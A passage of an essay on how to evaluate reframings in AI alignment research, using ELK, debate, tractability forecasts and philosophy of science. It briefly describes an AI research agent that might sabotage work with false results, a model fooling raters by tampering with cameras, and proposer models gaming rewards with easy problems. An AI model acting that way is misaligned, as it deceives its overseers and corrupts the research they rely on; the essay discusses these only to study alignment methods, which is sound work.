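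An idea's distance from earlier work is a weak guide to its quality. Mule and colleagues point out that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail in practice. A reframing that stays close to earlier work can also be valuable if it turns a vague worry into a question that somebody can work on.

### Rating the ELK report in December 2021

Suppose a funder had wanted outcome, feasibility and novelty scores for the ELK report when it came out in December 2021. The report had no benchmark, so even a perfect outcome judge would have had nothing to predict. The funder could have insisted on the old measure, which is whether people approve of a plan after seeing its predicted video. Take 100 plans whose videos all show a diamond on its pedestal, but where 10 of the diamonds are fake. People who see only the videos approve all 100 plans. People who can also question an honest reporter approve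 90, so adding the reporter lowers the score on the old measure.

| Measure | Videos alone | Videos and an honest reporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of plans that people approve | 100% | 90% |
| Share of approved plans that keep the diamond safe | 90% | 100% |

ELK loses on the old measure. It wins on the new one, but the funder could not have used that measure in a real vault, because computing it requires knowledge that the raters lack.

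The feasibility rating would have depended on what the funder took the project to be. If the project was to write a report that stated the problem and explained why simple solutions fail, it had already succeeded. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard, and a judge might have given that a 70 percent chance. The chance of finding a full solution for the worst case within a year had to be low, say 5 percent, because Christiano was unsure that one exists.

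Even if all three estimates were right, the funder would still have to decide which goal to fund. A forecaster who gave the full solution a 5 percent chance would get a Brier score of 0.05², or 0.0025, if nobody found it in time. That score is nearly perfect, but the forecaster could get it without knowing whether the question was worth asking.

The novelty rating would probably have been modest. Christiano and colleagues wrote that many researchers had pointed out similar problems over the previous ten years, and claimed mainly to have made the discussion more precise. A fair judge using Kanke's three labels might have called the report a close variant. Software that compares a text only with academic papers might have labelled it distinct, because much of the earlier discussion took place on blogs and forums. Neither label would have credited the added precision, which gave the builder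 and the breaker something definite to argue about.

The outcome, feasibility and novelty scores measure wins on benchmarks, the chance of finishing and distance from earlier papers. None of them covers the argument that solving the new problem would help with the original one. For ELK, the argument is that honest answers would let people reject plans that only look good. A reader can check that argument for holes.

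### Why adding the scores together does not help

One natural repair is to combine the three ratings, so that a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. To test this, imagine a rival report from the same month. Its research question is how to train a model to report which of its predicted videos would surprise a viewer. It uses the same vault and the same game between builder and breaker as ELK, and it is equally difficult and equally far from earlier work. The question is reasonable, but answering it would do nothing to protect the diamond, because a well-hidden theft produces a video that surprises nobody.

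The table compares ELK and its rival with two other proposals, one to install better cameras and one to have the model write its reports in an invented language. The ratings are made up, and outcome is set to 0.5 wherever there is no shared measure. The last two columns give the weighted sums, with the weights listed in the order outcome, feasibility, novelty.

| Proposal | Outcome | Feasibility | Novelty | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
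| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better cameras | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| ELK | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Reports on surprise | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Reports in an invented language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

With the more even weights, the cameras come first. Putting most of the weight on novelty lifts ELK above the cameras, but it lifts the useless reports on surprise by the same amount and puts the invented language far ahead of everything else. ELK and the reports on surprise have the same three ratings, so any formula gives them the same score, whether it weights the ratings, multiplies them, sets minimum values or uses a neural network trained on them.

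This reasoning shows that a combination of outcome, feasibility and novelty scores can fail to tell a good reframing from a bad one, but not that it usually will. If good reframings tended to have a recognizable profile, such as high novelty with middling feasibility, a formula using those scores could find them more often than chance, even without measuring what makes them good.

It also assumes that raters judge the three qualities separately. The top level of the novelty scale that Schopf and Färber used is for ideas that may open new research directions, so a rater could rate ELK above the reports on surprise because it seemed more promising. That rater would credit the reframing, but only by judging its value as well as its distance from earlier work. Premise 5 does not hold for such a scale.

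### Number-go-up, normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a precise metric improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering these questions, because they can run more experiments and check proofs. In "conceptual research", they can do neither and must rely mainly on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some kinds of political debate, where disagreements last a long time.

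Carlsmith lists both the original debate paper and the ELK report as conceptual research. An outcome score is made for number-go-up research, so it unsurprisingly has no way to handle them. But his categories also expose a weakness in the argument. He defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense, because others could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Euler's work on the bridges of Königsberg does not count either, because anyone who followed the proof could see at once that the new question was a good one.

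So changing the question does not by itself put a piece of research beyond evaluation. Evaluation is difficult when nobody can test or prove the connecting argument at the time of the decision, but a test or proof can become possible later. Carlsmith notes that more capable AI systems have made it easier to test some ideas about supervising AI that used to be purely theoretical. Debate already had a theorem and a small experiment behind it in 2018, while ELK had neither in 2021. Christiano and colleagues expected experiments to come later, once they had an approach that worked in every simple case they could think of.

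### Hard-to-supervise judgments

Better human judgment could credit a reframing that the scores miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that it will be reliable enough. They focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of their examples is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Choosing between frames is part of that task. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the debate paper, co-wrote the paper.

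Bowkis and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as AI systems do more of the research. At first, people set the targets and AI agents work toward them. Later, the agents also invent new research paradigms and metrics, while people evaluate the results much as a funding body would. Their example of what agents might one day invent is weak-to-strong generalization, which studies whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels and outperform it. Its metric is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling that a training method closes. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the trained model reaches 75, PGR is 15/20, or 75 percent.

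Once someone has defined PGR, researchers can measure progress by how much they raise it. Raising it from 75 to 90 percent helps with alignment only if a weak model supervising a strong one is enough like a person supervising a system more capable than any human. A higher PGR is not evidence of that similarity. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent proposes a flawed metric, the flaw spreads to all the research that optimizes for it. An outcome judge could then predict every result correctly even though the problem was badly framed.

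Checking for missing ideas is harder still. If an AI reviewer reports that a research plan depends on a camera the system can tamper with, the researchers can check that claim. But if it reports that nothing is missing, the researchers can confirm this only by searching for unasked questions themselves, which is the work they wanted the reviewer to do. Subskill scores have the same weakness because they apply only to proposals that somebody has made, so a system loses no points for failing to propose a better question.

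### How much the argument establishes

The argument could support three claims, the weakest of which is that present scores do not credit reframings. The design of the tests largely supports this claim. Because Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem in advance, a system gains nothing by showing that another problem matters more. The best model they tested had 2.3 times the experts' experimental taste, but that result does not show whether it could choose a problem. Trehan and Chopra observe that researchers often have to pick a direction before they have a verifiable objective, but their own test still supplies the research goal. Kanke's agents could choose their own questions, and about 5 percent of their experiments opened a new direction, but the study did not assess whether any of those directions was a better frame. How judges respond to a real reframing is a separate, empirical question.

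A stronger claim is that no combination of the three scores can credit a reframing. The example of the reports on surprise supports this if "credit" means reliably separating good frames from bad ones, and if the scores keep their narrow meanings. The conclusion would no longer follow if the outcome score also measured how far researchers get with the subproblems a frame opens, but that would be a different score, which would have to be justified separately.

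The argument leaves open whether some other kind of score could credit a reframing. Citations, for instance, let people compare papers that share no benchmark. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, asks models to predict how quickly papers gain citations, and *Proof of Time* scores forecasts against later citation counts, conference awards and leaderboard results. A citation score would have rated the paper on generative adversarial networks highly, but it would also reward a fashionable mistake. Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect the visibility of a laboratory and the prestige of a venue more than the quality of the research, and that they arrive years late. *TastyBench* describes its own measure as probably flawed.

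Expert preference, the standard in Anthropic's TASTE test, does not require a shared benchmark either. Researchers who read the ELK report alongside the imaginary one on surprise could see that only ELK would help protect the diamond. But they could be wrong about harder cases. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in without evidence. Physicists could correct that mistake by experiment, but people might discover that they were wrong to believe a powerful AI system was safe only after somebody has deployed it.

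That is a reason to distrust a score for reframings and to check how often it is wrong, but it does not show that such a score is impossible. The researchers who stress the difficulty also suggest ways to measure it. Bowkis and colleagues would use finished research that a model has not seen, or tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle errors in conceptual work and testing whether AI helps people find errors they had missed. Tests like these could show how well a judge recognizes a good question or a missing one, at least where somebody already knows the answer.

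## The reply that a reframing can be judged by the subproblems it opens

Researchers can judge a question by working on it and seeing how far they get, so they do not have to recognize a good one on sight. When a problem is stuck, they do not know what to do next. A good reframing turns the problem into narrower questions, researchers answer some of them, and outsiders can see that they have. The old and new framings may share no benchmark, but anyone can ask whether work under each is making progress.

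The existing scores are also useful under this reply to the critics. Whether somebody will solve a given subproblem within two years is a feasibility question, and a judge can answer it on the day a new frame appears. A system that forecasts feasibility well could rate ELK by listing the narrower questions it opens, such as whether a penalty on computing time can rule out the human simulator, and estimating how many of them people will answer. That would estimate downstream tractability, which is how far a frame's subproblems are solvable. ELK and debate have both had years of follow-up work, so people can compare such estimates with the results.

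Some alignment researchers already plan their work in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team sketches safety cases for promising approaches. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe. The team looks for gaps in each sketch and expects to state many of them as well-defined subproblems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. The advantage, according to *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), is that people can work on the parts in parallel and check the answers with proofs and experiments.

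### Auxiliary problems and reductions

The idea is older than AI. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Polya called a problem auxiliary if people consider it only because it may help them solve another. He compared someone who never looks for an auxiliary problem to an insect that keeps flying at a closed window when the next one is open.

In one of Polya's examples, the problem is to find the diagonal of a box whose edges are known. The auxiliary problem is to find the diagonal of a rectangle, which is easier. If the box measures 3 by 4 by 12, the diagonal of its base is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This diagonal and the upright edge are the sides of a second rectangle, which stands inside the box. The diagonal of that rectangle, √(5² + 12²) = 13, is also the diagonal of the box. Solving the auxiliary problem twice therefore solves the original one, but the solver has to notice the second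 rectangle.

Other auxiliary problems need no such extra step. To solve x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, Polya writes y for x² and solves y² − 13y + 36 = 0 instead. The answers are y = 4 and y = 9, so x is 2, −2, 3 or −3. The two equations are equivalent, because a solution to either gives a solution to the other. Polya thought moving to a non-equivalent problem was riskier, though often useful. He also warned that people who replace a condition with a narrower one, and then replace that with a wider one, may lose track of the original problem completely.

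Computer scientists prove such connections in advance. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns every case of A into a case of B with the same answer. Suppose a university wants to know whether its exams fit into ten time slots without any student having two at once. The university can draw a dot for each exam and a line between any two exams that share a student. The exams fit if and only if someone can color the dots with ten colors so that no line joins two dots of the same color. The drawing takes little time, so a fast method for coloring dots would also give a fast method for scheduling exams. Computer scientists can prove this before they have a fast method for either problem.

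A reduction therefore provides a theorem as the **connecting argument**, the reason to believe that solving the subproblems would solve or reduce the original problem. Alignment researchers rarely have an argument this strong. They can usually only hope that solving the subproblems will help, like someone who can find the diagonal of a rectangle and hopes this will help find the diagonal of a box.

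### Progress over time

The philosopher Imre Lakatos applied a similar test to whole lines of research. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued that people should judge a series of theories rather than one theory at a time. He called the move from each theory to the next a problem-shift. The shift is progressive if every new theory predicts more than the one before and at least some of the extra predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the return of Halley's comet as an example of such a prediction, because nobody could have predicted the time and place so exactly without Newton's theory.

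Lakatos also described where Newton's subproblems came from. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed sun. He then let the sun and planet move around their common center of gravity, added more planets, and replaced the points with balls. Lakatos thought that Newton and his colleagues could foresee most of these steps from the first crude model. If so, people can sometimes list a frame's subproblems near the start, as they must to forecast them.

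Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, proposed judging theories by the number of problems they have solved, with a deduction for the difficulties they create. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) argued that every theory has infinitely many consequences, so people can seldom say which of two theories predicts more, whereas the problems a theory has already solved are finite in number. In Shan's example from *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*, a theory that has solved 50 significant problems and created 10 serious difficulties does better than one that has solved 10 and created 50.

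Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that it was reasonable in the sixteenth century to work on Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the sun, although the evidence did not yet justify accepting it. Von Eckardt (1990) explains in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality* that Laudan thought it rational to pursue a research tradition that is progressing faster than any rival. Von Eckardt criticizes this rule, but it is attractive for judging a reframing, since a new frame may improve quickly long before its total progress is impressive.

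Laudan admitted that he had no clear rules for telling one problem from two or for weighing their importance. Both gaps would matter in a score. Somebody could split one subproblem into five and report five successes. Importance is harder to handle. Noretta Koertge, one of Laudan's critics, points out in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* that on his account researchers get both their problems and the ranking of them from their tradition. People who adopt a new frame might therefore solve many problems that nobody outside it has reason to care about.

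### A procedure and an invented example

To turn the reply into a score, evaluators have to settle most of the details before the work begins:

1. Write down the original problem and the connecting argument.
2. List the subproblems and say what result would count as solving each.
3. Forecast the chance that people will solve each one by a given date, with a stated number of researchers and a stated budget.
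4. Forecast the chance that the same researchers and budget would solve the old problem by direct attack.
5. On dates fixed in advance, record what people have solved, grade the forecasts and revise the rest.

Setting the list of subproblems in advance stops people from splitting them afterwards to inflate the count. The Brier score is adequate for grading the forecasts, since each one is a probability.

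The following numbers are invented. A group wants a test that shows when an AI system is lying about something people cannot check. The direct attack is to train a lie detector on whatever examples are available and hope that it works on the hard cases, and the group gives this a 2 percent chance. Somebody proposes a new frame with three subproblems. The group would need a large set of questions to which the system certainly knows the answers (60 percent), software that can read the system's internal activity while it replies (50 percent), and a statistical method that keeps false alarms rare (40 percent). If the three are independent, the chance of solving them all is

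0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

The new frame's tractability score is 12 percent, the chance of solving all three parts. It can't be compared directly with the 2 percent chance of solving the original problem by direct attack, because the group must still multiply it by the chance that solving all three parts would produce a working test. If lies about easy questions probably leave the same internal traces as lies about hard ones, that chance might be 30 percent, and the frame gives 0.12 × 0.30, or 3.6 percent, nearly twice the chance from direct attack. If the traces probably differ, it might be 5 percent, and the frame gives 0.6 percent, less than a third of the chance from direct attack, even though its tractability score is still 12 percent.

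| Stage | Chance of solving all three parts | Chance of solving the original, strong connection (30%) | Chance of solving the original, weak connection (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 12% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| After solving the first two parts | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| After solving all three parts | 100% | 30% | 5% |

Progress on the subproblems improves the odds by the same factor whether the frame's connection is weak or strong. After two successes out of three, the frame with the weak connection is only as likely to succeed as direct attack. The frame with the strong connection is six times as likely to succeed as the weak one at every stage, but the group may not be able to tell from its solved subproblems which of the two it is working in. For the frame to beat direct attack at the start, the connection needs a chance of at least 2/12, or about 17 percent.

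The assumption of independence also matters. If one very capable AI system would either solve all three parts or get stuck on the hardest, the chance of solving all three could be as high as 40 percent. With the strong connection, the frame would have a 12 percent chance before anyone had started. The calculation also leaves out partial success, though two solved parts might be useful for something else.

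### Solvable but irrelevant

The frame with the weak connection illustrates the most damaging objection to the reply. Shan discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Alexander Bird in which everybody accepts a false theory and keeps solving the problems that arise from it. On Laudan's measure, science is progressing, and it would go backwards if people replaced the false theory with a true one that had not yet solved as many problems.

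People in alignment can make the same mistake if they keep raising PGR for its own sake. Polya noted that in mathematics, anybody who has solved one problem can easily make up others that the same solution will answer, but that these tend to be uninteresting. He wrote that finding a new problem that is both interesting and within reach takes "experience, taste, and good luck". The tractability score was supposed to help measure taste, but Polya's remark suggests that people already need taste to choose the subproblems.

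Shan tries to repair Laudan's account by counting defining problems, as well as solving them, as progress. Charles Darwin, for instance, contributed new questions about how selection acts on variation as well as answers. In Shan's account, a problem and its solution are useful if the way of defining and solving the problem is repeatable and gives others a reliable framework for solving more problems and posing testable new ones in other areas. This is a better test than a bare count, because it is harder to produce useful work in several fields than to pile up easy answers in one. But a frame might pass this test and still not help with the original problem. For example, research on the statistics of false alarms could be useful in medicine without ever helping anyone catch a lying AI system.

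A defender can reply that nobody should use the tractability score alone. The evaluators wrote down the connecting argument at the first step, and they can refuse to count any subproblem that isn't part of it. I think this answers the objection in principle, but it moves most of the difficulty into the connecting argument.

### Late verdicts, able solvers and useful failures

Even with a sound connecting argument, progress may come too late to help anyone decide. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, counted in units of hydrogen. Chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5, but Prout's followers blamed impure samples and worked on better ways to purify them. In 1860 Jean Stas concluded that the claim had no foundation. Ernest Rutherford's school began to work out only around 1910 that two pure elements can differ in weight yet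 behave identically in every chemical reaction, so no chemical method could separate them. Anyone who judged the program by its record at a fixed date in the nineteenth century would probably have advised giving it up.

Lakatos thought such delays were normal. People often recognize an experiment as decisive only decades later, and a degenerating program may recover. Any verdict on a fixed date is therefore provisional. Under Laudan's distinction, a funder deciding whether to pay for two more years of work needs only a reason to pursue the frame. Early results on the easier subproblems may provide one. But an evaluator who relies on early results will favor frames that produce them. Lakatos noticed that setbacks lead most scientists to leave a program for others that offer "cheaper successes".

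A related worry is that the solvers may deserve the credit. A brilliant team that solves three subproblems in a year might have done equally well with three others. Conversely, a promising reframing can be neglected. Gregor Mendel published a promising framework for the study of heredity in 1865, but, as Shan recounts, other researchers missed its importance until 1900. Someone who checked in 1880 would have found almost no progress, because hardly anybody had tried. The record should therefore distinguish between subproblems that people attempted without success and those that nobody attempted.

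Giving the same solvers both frames would separate the frame's effect from the solvers'. This is expensive with human researchers, who also remember the first frame when they start on the second. It is easier with AI systems because developers can copy them. *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on training models with problems written by another model, describes an earlier method that trains a copy of the solver on a group of generated problems and then tests the copy on a separate reference set. Since the copies start out identical, any difference in scores between copies trained on different groups must come from the problems or from chance. A similar experiment could give identical research agents the same budget and different frames, but it would still need a shared test, which nobody has for many alignment problems.

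Some frames are valuable even though their subproblems have no solution. Lakatos held that the work on purification would have been worthwhile even if Prout had been entirely wrong, because it defeated a series of mistaken theories of purification. Yang and colleagues count it as a valid result when a system shows that an effect does not replicate, or that a question cannot be tested with the available measurements. A plain tractability score would give no credit for either kind of result.

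Evaluators can fix that by forecasting both whether people will solve each subproblem and whether they will settle it, either by solving it or by proving that it can't be solved. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that somebody finds a method, a 30 percent chance that somebody proves none exists, and a 30 percent chance that the question stays open. The chance of settling it is 70 percent, but only the 40 percent counts toward the chance that the frame will solve the original problem. A proof of impossibility is still useful, because people then know to stop and try a different frame.

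### Training a system on the score

The argument so far assumes that people use tractability to evaluate frames. If developers also used it as a reward, a model would learn to propose questions with easy answers, because these would get the highest reward. Self-play shows how this can happen and what developers can do about it. In the relevant kind of self-play, a proposer model writes problems, a solver attempts them and a checker marks the answers. The proposer's reward depends partly on how well the solver does.

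One remedy is to reward easy problems less. Among problems the solver can solve at all, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) gives more reward for those with lower success rates. But a proposer can still keep writing problems with the same few structures, or make problems harder merely by making them bigger. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes measures against both. Its method shows the proposer varied examples and uses problems of medium difficulty to track what the solver can currently do. As the solver improves, the method changes which structures earn the proposer a reward.

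None of this makes a problem relevant. *CompassPlay* points out that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills and contribute differently to what the developers want the solver to learn. Its method therefore measures relevance directly. It compares how training on a problem would change the solver's parameters with the change that would improve the solver on a set of reference problems. The proposer receives a larger reward when the directions of the two changes agree more closely.

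In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a third model, the guide, rates each new problem partly by how closely it relates to a target problem that the solver has failed to solve. The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

Suppose the solver succeeds on a quarter of its attempts at a new problem, so that R_solve is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the guide rates the problem 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it has little to do with the target, the reward is 0.15. A problem that the solver gets right half the time, with a guide rating of 0.9, earns 0.45. Multiplying by the guide's rating serves the same purpose as the connecting argument in the invented example, since a solvable problem earns little if it doesn't help with the target.

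These remedies suggest that developers can discourage a model from posing easy, irrelevant questions, at least where they have target problems with answers that a computer can check. A reframing of an alignment problem usually offers no such target. The guide's rating could also count against good reframings. Asking a model what it knows has little surface resemblance to rating videos of a diamond, so a guide that rated problems by resemblance might have given ELK a low rating. The rating also depends on the researchers' own judgment of what makes a useful problem, because they read generated problems over a long test run, noted their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize them.

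### Can anyone score the connecting argument?

The connecting argument could be treated as one more forecast, but that forecast would be hard to check. A judge would state the chance that solving all the subproblems would solve the original problem, and evaluators could check it only if people did solve them all. With the invented numbers, that would happen for about 12 frames in every 100. If the chance were 30 percent, three or four of those 12 would lead to a solution to the original problem. If it were 5 percent, usually one or none would. Evaluators would need hundreds of frames and many years to find out whether a judge can distinguish a 30 percent chance from a 5 percent one. For a problem such as catching hidden lies, they might not even know when somebody had succeeded.

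Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a work on mathematics, offers a faster test. It follows a class trying to prove that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher splits this formula into smaller claims, called lemmas, that should together imply it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the class then has a further conjecture to examine, that the lemmas do imply the formula. This conjecture is a connecting argument, and the students can challenge it without proving any of the lemmas. They look for a solid that satisfies every lemma but breaks the formula, which would show that the proof has left something out.

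A critic can test an alignment frame in the same way, by describing a situation in which researchers have solved every subproblem but the original problem remains. The imaginary project on reporting surprise fails this test because a well-hidden theft surprises nobody. The test takes minutes and needs no experiment. Unlike the outcome, feasibility and novelty scores, it distinguishes the project from ELK.

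The test works best when somebody has written the argument out in full. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) does this for an AI agent that carries out research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developers train the agent through debate, and the argument that it is safe rests on four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
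- Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
- The company uses the agent in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

The sketch also lists open research problems whose solutions could make the argument compelling. A critic can attack any of the four claims, or accept them all and look for a disaster they don't rule out. For example, an agent might answer every question honestly and do its damage through something nobody thought to ask about. If the four claims allow for such an agent, the argument needs a fifth claim, and researchers have a new subproblem.

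Evaluators could score this skill by adapting Carlsmith's suggestion of planted errors. They could take connecting arguments that experts consider sound, remove a necessary step from half of them, and count how often a judge notices. They could also test judges on old arguments whose gaps people found only later, provided the judges had not read about those gaps. A system that did well would have shown a skill that outcome, feasibility and novelty scores do not measure, and evaluators would not have to wait for anyone to solve the subproblems.

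But the test still depends on experts to decide which arguments are sound enough to include. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the experts have to agree only about particular gaps, which others can usually see once somebody has pointed them out. Agreeing on whether ELK was a better question than its rivals would be much harder. The larger weakness is that finding no gap proves little, because the critic may have missed one. Such a score would therefore be more useful for rejecting bad reframings than for confirming good ones.

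## The view that reframing is overrated or can be scored directly

Critics of subskill scores and people who would judge a frame by its subproblems both treat ELK and debate as great successes. A skeptic can reply that hindsight makes famous ideas look more valuable than they were, and that reframings were never the most valuable choices in alignment. Separately, someone might agree that reframing matters but think it is a skill like any other, which a good test could score directly.

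### Precursors

ELK looks less original beside earlier work. Christiano and colleagues trace ontology identification to a paper on "ontological crises". It was the first write-up of the problem they knew of, and it already proposed a solution. They consider a later version, the "pointers problem", essentially equivalent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had also discussed essentially the same failure as the human simulator.

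Debate also drew on familiar ideas. Since the 1980s, computer scientists had studied interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. Irving and colleagues needed only two sentences to prove their theorem about PSPACE, because the proof rests mostly on a textbook result. They also pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, was already a kind of debate with the rules of Go as the judge. They came to debate through amplification, and their main contribution was to make a person the judge and use the game for alignment.

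This is good evidence against the idea that a lone researcher sees a new question in a flash. It is weaker evidence against the value of the reframing, because a frame has four parts and earlier writers may have settled only some of them. Researchers working on ontology identification already had ELK's question. Christiano and colleagues changed what counts as success by requiring a solution to work in the worst case, but only for clear-cut facts, and they specified a model trained by gradient descent. These changes still reframed the problem, but most of the credit goes to their precision, which is easier to score than originality. An evaluator can give two researchers the same problem statement and check whether they agree on what would solve it.

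Christiano and colleagues say they disagree with Yudkowsky because they make a different prediction about which aspects of the problem are most productive to work on first. If choosing a frame partly involves making such a prediction, someone can grade the prediction.

### The reframings nobody remembers

Suppose people can name ten celebrated reframings in a field. Whether this is impressive depends on how many other reframings researchers tried. In the invented figures below, each celebrated reframing is worth as much as 30 ordinary projects, the failures are worth nothing, and every attempt takes as much effort as one ordinary project.

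| | 20 attempts | 500 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrated reframings | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 50% | 2% |
| Average value of an attempt, in ordinary projects | 15 | 0.6 |

If one successful reframing takes 20 attempts, researchers would do better to drop almost everything else and look for new frames, but if it takes 500, they would do better to stay with ordinary projects. The two options break even at 300 attempts, and nobody knows the real number for alignment. People who list great reframings from memory will leave out the failed ones, which may have left behind only a forum post or a page in a notebook.

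The skeptic has to apply the same rule to ordinary work, since people forget failed experiments too. The effort lost to each failure also matters, and a researcher can often discard a bad frame in a few days, as the builder and breaker do on paper. If each of the 490 failures takes a tenth of the effort of an ordinary project and each of the 10 successes takes as much as a whole one, the 500 attempts take the effort of 49 + 10 = 59 projects. They produce the value of 300 projects, or about 5 times what ordinary projects would produce with the same effort. A success rate of 2 percent therefore doesn't show that people overrate reframing, though it does make a way of spotting good frames early more useful.

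### Valuable compared with what?

The value of a choice depends on what would have happened without it. One way to judge the value of an idea is to estimate when somebody else would have had it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that set out natural selection, so biologists would probably have had the theory at about the same time without Darwin. Suppose a new frame leads to five useful results a year, and another researcher would have proposed it two years later. The person who proposed it first deserves credit for about ten results, even if work in the frame continues for thirty years.

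Precursors matter more here than they did for originality. If several people are close to an idea, the next may reach it soon after the first. But researchers had discussed problems like ELK for ten years without producing anything quite like the report, which suggests that nobody else was about to write one.

Another way to compare is to keep the idea and remove the work people did inside accepted frames. Debate relies on such work. Irving and colleagues knew that people could not judge every debate, so they planned to train a model to predict the verdicts, a technique from earlier research on learning from human ratings. Christiano and colleagues' plan for being handed a powerful AI system with little time to prepare also requires no other new question. They would train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and distrust any plan if even one reporter warned of tampering.

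Training models on human ratings, the frame that ELK and debate were meant to improve on, also has a strong record. Companies turned language models into usable assistants largely this way, and researchers improved the method for years without changing what counted as success. Much of the visible progress in getting models to do what people ask probably came from that work.

This is the skeptic's best point, but it can't be used to rank reframing against work within a frame. If a result worth 100 needs both a new frame and years of work inside it, removing either one loses all 100, so crediting each with the full loss gives a total of 200. A more useful question for a funder is whether one more attempt at reframing would add more than one more project in an existing frame. The answer depends on the state of the field. Where good subproblems have nobody working on them, another frame adds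 little, and a score that cannot credit reframings does less harm.

### Problem finding as a skill

Psychologists have measured problem finding for decades. In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) had 90 sixth graders list as many problems as they could about subjects such as school and health. They scored the lists for number, variety and rarity, and most reliability figures were above 0.8, where 1 means perfectly consistent. *We Can Boost IQ* reports a review of 111 creativity studies in which defining the problem had the largest effect among five parts of creative problem solving, at 0.93 standard deviations. *Expertise in Musical Improvisation and Creativity* recounts a long-term study of artists by Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi, in which scores for producing many varied ideas did not predict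 success. The researchers recommended measures of problem finding instead.

These results make it hard to argue that problem finding can't be measured, but the tests don't closely resemble alignment research. A child who lists twenty problems may not have found a good one. Two of the earlier studies that Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues review found that people with more varied ideas produced more problems, but slightly worse ones. The review of 111 studies counted restating a problem in many ways as part of defining it, but restating a problem can leave the frame unchanged.

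### A historical test

History offers a more direct test. An evaluator picks a date and collects reframings that researchers had proposed by then, some of which later mattered and some of which did not. A judge sees them along with other material from before the date, and ranks them by how much they will matter. Suppose there are ten, of which four mattered:

| Judge's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
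| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mattered later? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Pairing each of the four reframings that mattered with each of the six that did not gives 24 pairs. The one in first place ranks above all six that did not matter, those in third and fourth rank above five each, and the one in eighth ranks above two. The judge has therefore ordered 18 of the 24 pairs correctly, or 75 percent, where guessing would average 50. Unlike an outcome score, this score can compare reframings that share no benchmark.

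The result could be luck. A judge who ordered the ten at random would do at least this well in 27 of the 210 possible arrangements of "yes" and "no", or 13 percent of the time. With 40 reframings that mattered and 60 that did not, random ordering would reach 75 percent less than once in 10,000 tries. But alignment is a young field and may not have 40 reframings that everyone would agree mattered.

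The proportion of good reframings among the attempts also affects how useful the score is. Suppose a judge approves 80 percent of good reframings and 10 percent of bad ones. Among the 20 attempts in the earlier example, the judge approves 8 good ones and 1 bad one, so 89 percent of the approved reframings are good. Among the 500, the judge approves 8 good ones and 49 bad ones, so only 14 percent are good. That is still seven times the rate from picking at random, but if a funder relied on the score, most of the reframings they funded would be bad.

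Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, ran a test of this kind on research questions in astronomy. Several methods produced questions from papers published up to the end of 2020, and a language model then checked how papers from 2021 to 2026 had dealt with them. One question was whether a distant planet's atmosphere really contained as little water as it seemed to, or whether the way the data were analyzed had created that result. Three later studies suggested that the analysis was responsible. A test like this can therefore reward someone for doubting what a field assumes, which is one part of reframing.

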